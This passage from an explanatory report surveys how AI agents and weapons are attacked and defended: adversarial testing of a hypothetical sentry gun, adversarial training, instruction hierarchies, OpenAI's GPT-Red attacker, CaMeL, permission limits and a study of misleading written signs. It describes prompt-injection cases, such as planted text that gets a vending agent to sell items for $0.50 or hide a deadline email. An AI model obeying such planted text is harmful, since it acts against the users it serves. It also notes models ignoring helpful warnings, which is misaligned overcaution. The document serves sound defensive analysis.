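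The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, a critic of the outcome, points out that it has no clear content or legal status. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to opposition from the United States and Russia. So for now, how hard anyone tries to fool a weapon before it enters service depends on the state that wants to use it.

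### What a reviewer should ask for

A single failure rate is of little use to a reviewer without a description of the adversary behind it. Suppose a test report on the sentry gun contains these invented results:

| What the testers had | Scenes in which the gun fired at a civilian |
|---|---|
| No attack, ordinary scenes only | 1 of 1,000 |
| Two weeks, without a gun to practise on | 2 of 40 |
| Two weeks, with a gun to practise on | 14 of 40 |
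| Six months, with a gun to practise on | 31 of 40 |

A reviewer who saw only the top row would probably approve the gun. The other rows show that its safety depends on whether the enemy can get one. Armies lose equipment in battle and manufacturers sell it abroad, so the reviewer should assume the enemy eventually will. Nasr and colleagues follow a similar principle from computer security, where testers assume the attacker knows how the system works.

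The report should also describe the scenes in which the gun failed. If all 14 failures in the third row involved people carrying bags, the army could avoid using the gun near shoppers. If the failures had nothing obvious in common, the army would find it much harder to tell where the gun was safe to use.

Testers should attack the complete system as well as the model. An operator might catch the model's mistake or approve it without checking, and only a test with real operators under realistic time pressure would show which happens more often.

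After the manufacturer fixes a weakness, someone has to try new attacks on the repaired version. Replaying the old ones would just be another static test, and the manufacturer already knows those attacks.

Some of the test results have to stay secret, because a published list of patterns that fool the gun would help the enemy. But secrecy makes it easier to hide a bad result. The army could give the full report to reviewers who have security clearance and don't work for the office that is buying the gun.

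Approval shouldn't be permanent either. Once the gun is in service, the enemy can make a new attempt every day and learn from how it reacts, so a six-month test may soon be out of date. Directive 3000.09 calls for further testing when a system changes. A new enemy trick or the capture of a gun should also lead to further testing, even if the software hasn't changed. To notice new tricks, the deployer needs a record of each time the gun fired or held fire, and someone to investigate the cases that make no sense. The reviewer could also put an expiry date on the approval, so the army would have to retest the gun or stop using it.

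## Training and designing systems to resist inducement

Once testing has exposed a weakness, the developer can train the system to resist the attack, and the deployer can limit what the system can do if an attack still works. Training can also create a new danger, because a car trained to ignore writing in the street may drive past a real "Road Closed" sign.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means attacking a model while training it and correcting its mistakes. For each training example, a program searches for the change that makes the model most wrong. The training software then adjusts the model to do better on the changed example, and the search starts again on the adjusted model. The goal is:

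$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{a\in A}\;\ell\left(f_{\theta}(a(x)),\,y\right)\right]$$

The model *f* has adjustable numbers θ. An ordinary scene *x* comes from the range *D*, and *y* is its correct label. As in the formula for worst-case error, *a* is one of the changes in *A* that the adversary can make, but here it can differ between scenes. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most (the "max"), and the trainer looks for the model that keeps that loss as low as possible (the "min").

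Suppose the search finds a bag pattern that raises a sentry gun's "rifle" score for a shopper from 0.02 to 0.97. Training lowers the score, the search finds another pattern that fools the adjusted model, and the cycle repeats over a very large number of examples. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly ten times as much computing.

The model learns only from the changes that the search tries. If *A* contains patterned bags but no patterned hats, training doesn't prepare the gun for patterned hats. A weak search also leaves gaps inside *A*, because the model learns to resist the attacks the search finds but may stay just as vulnerable to better ones. MetaSecAlign, for example, resisted known attacks well but failed against adaptive ones.

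Physical patterns add a further problem. Engineers can produce millions of them only by simulation, and simulated patterns often behave differently outdoors.

### Ranking instructions by source

Unlike the trainer of a sentry gun, who knows the correct label for a shopper, the trainer of an agent first has to decide whose instructions the agent should obey. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models at the time to an operating system that gives every program full control of the computer. It proposes that models defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. The developer usually ranks above the user, and both rank above text from a tool. A training example might contain a request to summarise a web page that has a conflicting instruction planted in it, and the training would reward the summary.

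Models also learn this ranking from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that models in recorded conversations almost always obey the developer's instructions, so new models trained on those conversations learn to do the same. But the ranking depends on correct labels. If software pastes a web page into the user's part of the prompt, the model gives a stranger's text the user's authority, and training the model to follow the ranking more reliably makes it more likely to obey that text.

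Developers can mark the source of a text in several ways. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares special tokens that mark where instructions and data begin, a learned signal added to every token to show its rank, and a version that adds this signal to the model's intermediate calculations. An attacker can imitate a marker in ordinary text, as participants in the Gray Swan competition did. Faking a signal on each token should be much harder, because the developer's software adds it. The model can still give the signal too little weight, because following it is a learned tendency.

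### How GPT-Red learns to attack

People can't write enough attacks to train a large model. In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker for its Atlas browser in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*. In July 2026, it presented a stronger successor in *GPT‑Red*.

GPT-Red is a language model trained through self-play, against other models that were learning at the same time. Each exercise specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when the attack succeeds, and the defending models earn one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

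Rewarding the model for finishing the task matters because it could otherwise resist every attack by refusing to do anything. OpenAI reports that the training left normal capabilities unaffected, but gives no figures.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers in a copy of the Gray Swan competition, using scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1, an older model, in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

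The company then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family.

### Results against GPT-Red and against outsiders

In August 2026 OpenAI added test results to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The attacks came either directly from the user or indirectly through a tool. GPT-Red could plant only one message in each case, and the results give the share of its attempts that succeeded.

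According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol worked, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because the agent has to use the outside text that contains them to do its job, while it can often refuse a user who asks it to break the developer's rules.

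OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next generation did much better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the figure for Astra's sister model, GPT-6 Sol.

| Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |

The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is eighteenfold, but OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra as it used in the test. On Gray Swan's collection of 1,810 attacks, which comes from outside OpenAI, the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, roughly a threefold improvement. The ratios aren't strictly comparable because the two measures differ, but we would expect a smaller gain against outside attacks if training protects best against the attacks it used.

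### Separating the planner from the reader

A deployer can also assume that the model will sometimes obey planted text and design the rest of the system accordingly. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) splits the agent into two models. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, while the other reads the untrusted material but has no tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, recording where each piece of data came from and checking the deployer's rules before every tool call.

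In the example of the user who asked for urgent emails, one message contained an instruction to hide an email about a deadline by marking it as read. Under CaMeL, the planning model would write a short program to fetch the emails, find out which are urgent and display those. The planted instruction would reach only the reading model, which can't mark emails as read.

The user could still miss the deadline. If the reading model sees all the emails together, the planted text might cause it to rate the deadline email as not urgent. Having the model judge each email separately would prevent that. More generally, though, CaMeL controls what an agent does with information but can't ensure that the information is right.

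CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls the performance comparable, though CaMeL completed one-twelfth fewer tasks than the unprotected agent.

The design works poorly for some tasks. When a user asks an agent to install a program by following the steps on a website, the planner has to read the page before it can write the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also points out that the plans run in a version of the programming language Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

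### Narrow permissions

Most deployers use simpler limits. TechRepublic advises them to give an agent only the tools its task requires. An assistant that only summarises email, for example, doesn't need permission to delete it. TechRepublic also advises having ordinary software check every tool call against the user's permissions.

Broad permissions leave large gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a system that lets its agent send email. Planted text can make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message without breaking any rule. A rule against sending company files to addresses found in strangers' messages would stop this, but the software would have to track where each address came from.

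Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports on a talk by Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP. Fogel described cases in which a list of approved commands made an attack easier, because the agent already had permission to run every command the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agent.

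Fogel also discussed a rule of thumb from Meta. Without human approval, an agent should have at most two of these three things in one session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with outsiders. He called the rule helpful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two. In the hidden deadline attack, for example, the agent harmed its user without sending anything to anyone.

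### Why people approve too readily

The deployer can make the agent ask before taking irreversible actions, such as many payments. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. The tests covered many kinds of mistakes, so they don't isolate resistance to planted text.

| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told when to ask | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, told when to ask |
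|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The instruction to ask helped the careless model far more than the careful one. Both models made fewer unauthorised transactions, but Astra leaked data about as often as before.

Asking the user to approve a purchase helps only if the user considers the question. In the earlier example, planted pages divert one in 5,000 purchases from new sellers, so someone who makes one such purchase a week will meet a fraudulent request about once in 96 years. Every other time, "yes" is the right answer, and reading the details only wastes a few seconds on work the user bought the agent to avoid.

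The user may also rely on the agent's explanation of why a payment is needed, and the planted text can influence that explanation. It is safer if ordinary software displays the amount and the recipient, and if the agent asks so rarely that a question seems unusual.

Military operators face the same problem with much less time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the battery's system classified the jet as an incoming missile. Nobody had tricked the system, but an American review of Patriot's performance in the war noted that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

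### The real "Road Closed" sign

Even with limits on its actions, a self-driving car has to decide which signs to obey. It can't safely obey every sign, because anyone could then steer it with a printed one, but it has to obey some to avoid hazards such as a hole that road workers have marked. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this difficulty "trust boundary confusion".

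Researchers tested seven vision-language models by adding written messages to pictures and asking each model to plan a task. Some messages were helpful, such as a notice that a microwave was out of use or that a picture was under copyright. Others were misleading, such as an order to throw the user's credit card in the bin. A message counted as followed if it moved the plan closer to what the message called for than to what the user wanted. They then repeated the tests with a defence of their own.

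| Model | Misleading messages followed | Helpful messages followed | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

These models are older, but GPT-5's results show why measuring only attack success isn't enough. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading messages, which would be a perfect score on that measure. But it also ignored more than 96% of the helpful ones, even though it could read the text well.

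A simple filter had the same fault. When the researchers told a model to detect and remove any text that looked like an instruction, the agent followed 0% of both the misleading and the helpful messages.

Their own defence calls the model three times. In the first call, the model lists every sign and piece of writing in the picture. In the second, it compares the list with the user's request and classifies the writing as either a legitimate warning or an attempt to take over the task. In the third, it plans the action, following the writing if it is a warning and ignoring it otherwise.

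In one edited street scene, the user told the car to drive forward past a "Road Closed" sign. The unprotected model drove on, while the protected one stopped. In another, a billboard read "TURN RIGHT", and the unprotected model turned right while the protected one kept going. These are single examples, and many of the other tests involved editing photographs rather than driving. The protected model also makes three calls instead of one, which takes longer, and that delay matters in a moving car.

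The defence checks whether a sign fits the rest of the scene, so it can miss a false sign that is plausible. When somebody put the words "Safe to land" on a roof full of people, the model could reject the sign because the people were visible. A false "Road Closed" sign on an empty road contradicts nothing in the picture, so the defence would probably accept it and the car would stop, like the taxis that activists immobilised with traffic cones.

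An attacker who knows the model's internal workings can also hide a message in faint noise across the whole picture. With the defence in place, 34% to 56% of these misleading attacks still succeeded. Compressing the picture as a JPEG worked better, reducing their success rate to 3% to 8%, and it shouldn't stop a model from reading a normal road sign.

### Teaching a weapon to distrust the red cross

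A similar mistake in a weapon could kill medics. Suppose an army has lost soldiers to trucks with false red crosses, and its engineers add such trucks to the training data, labeled "military". If the false crosses look different from real ones, the model can learn the difference. Otherwise, it can only learn to give less weight to every red cross, including real ones.

Suppose engineers train the system on 500 pictures of real ambulances and 500 of disguised trucks that a camera can't tell apart from them. The best it can learn is to give every vehicle in both groups a "medical" score of about 0.5. If the weapon holds fire only above 0.6, it will disregard the crosses on all of these vehicles, even though perhaps 95% of the vehicles with crosses on the actual battlefield are genuine. The 0.5 reflects how many fakes the engineers put into the training data, not how many the enemy uses.

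More training on the same kind of picture can't teach a weapon to tell whether a vehicle's protective sign is genuine, because the picture doesn't show this. The weapon needs other information, such as a digital emblem it can verify or where the vehicle came from. Without such information, making the weapon more suspicious only moves the danger from the army's own soldiers to the wounded and those who treat them. It also weakens the sign's protection for everyone, as the compliance paradox predicts.

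### Comparing the other responses

A second sensor helps if the same trick doesn't deceive both. Suppose a pattern fools each of two sensors 10% of the time, and the weapon fires only when both report a target. The weapon would then fire on a bus carrying the pattern 1% of the time if the sensors' errors are independent, but still 10% of the time if the errors always coincide. Requiring both sensors to agree also makes it easier to hide a launcher, because the adversary has to fool only one of them. With the same 10% error rate and independent errors, that works 19% of the time, compared with 10% against a single sensor.

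Chang and colleagues' defence uses the same model for all three calls, so a model that misreads a sign may also misjudge it. Looking up a seller's account in a bank's records would be a more independent check than asking the shopping agent to reconsider.

Delay does little harm when the danger comes from acting. A bank can hold an unusual payment for a day, and the buyer of a dishwasher part will hardly notice. But a commander facing a launcher that is about to fire may have only minutes. The delay also has to be used to gather new evidence, for example by having a drone watch whether the people on a roof ever move, because otherwise the adversary loses nothing by waiting.

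A human check is most useful when the person sees the scene itself, not just the software's label for it. Having one person supervise twenty guns may be worse than having no supervisor, because the army may believe it has a safeguard and put the guns in more dangerous places.

Choosing a weapon's limit on civilian deaths at random, so that an adversary can't predict it, can make hostages more useful to the adversary. In the earlier example, the enemy learned to seize six hostages because the weapon had a fixed limit of five expected civilian deaths. If the deployer instead picks a limit between zero and five at random before each strike, six hostages still protect the launcher every time, and three now protect it half the time. Raising the top of the range would make six hostages less reliable protection, but only by killing them in some of the strikes, and it could permit illegal strikes.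 Randomness is better suited to checks that don't put anyone at risk, such as choosing which payments a person will review.

The deployer may also decide not to use the system. This is the right choice for a gun beside a market if an enemy can make it fire at shoppers and nobody can stop it in time. Going without the system also has risks, because frightened soldiers at a checkpoint shoot civilians by mistake too. Often the deployer can give up only the dangerous uses. For example, the gun can guard an empty coast, and a shopping agent can fill a basket and leave the payment to its user.

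### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

OpenAI has doubted that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Fogel told a conference in June 2026 that it was still unsolved because models can't reliably separate instructions from data. He wants deployers to focus on limiting what an agent can do after an attack succeeds.

Later the same month, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, described a public challenge to extract a secret from an AI assistant by sending it emails. All 6,000 attempts failed. He concluded that the training AI companies give their models appears to make these attacks much harder.

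The challenge used Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions never to run commands or reveal credentials because of anything in an email. The same model was much easier to attack when it used a graphical interface. The email result is therefore good evidence about a narrow assistant with strict rules, but weak evidence about an agent that operates a whole desktop.

Nobody has found a training method that guarantees resistance. Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025. The success rate of attacks has fallen a long way since, but at GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, a million planted messages as good as GPT-Red's would still succeed about 2,100 times. Newer models also aren't always more resistant. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI found its November models had become worse at resisting users who try to talk them out of their restrictions,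 and had to adjust when the models refuse.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one is talking about guarantees against attacks and the other about how often attacks succeed. A low success rate may be acceptable for an assistant that recommends restaurants. For an agent that can empty a company's bank account, a deployer would want a guarantee, which at present has to come from the software around the model. For example, a payment program can reject any payment over $200, regardless of what the model has read.
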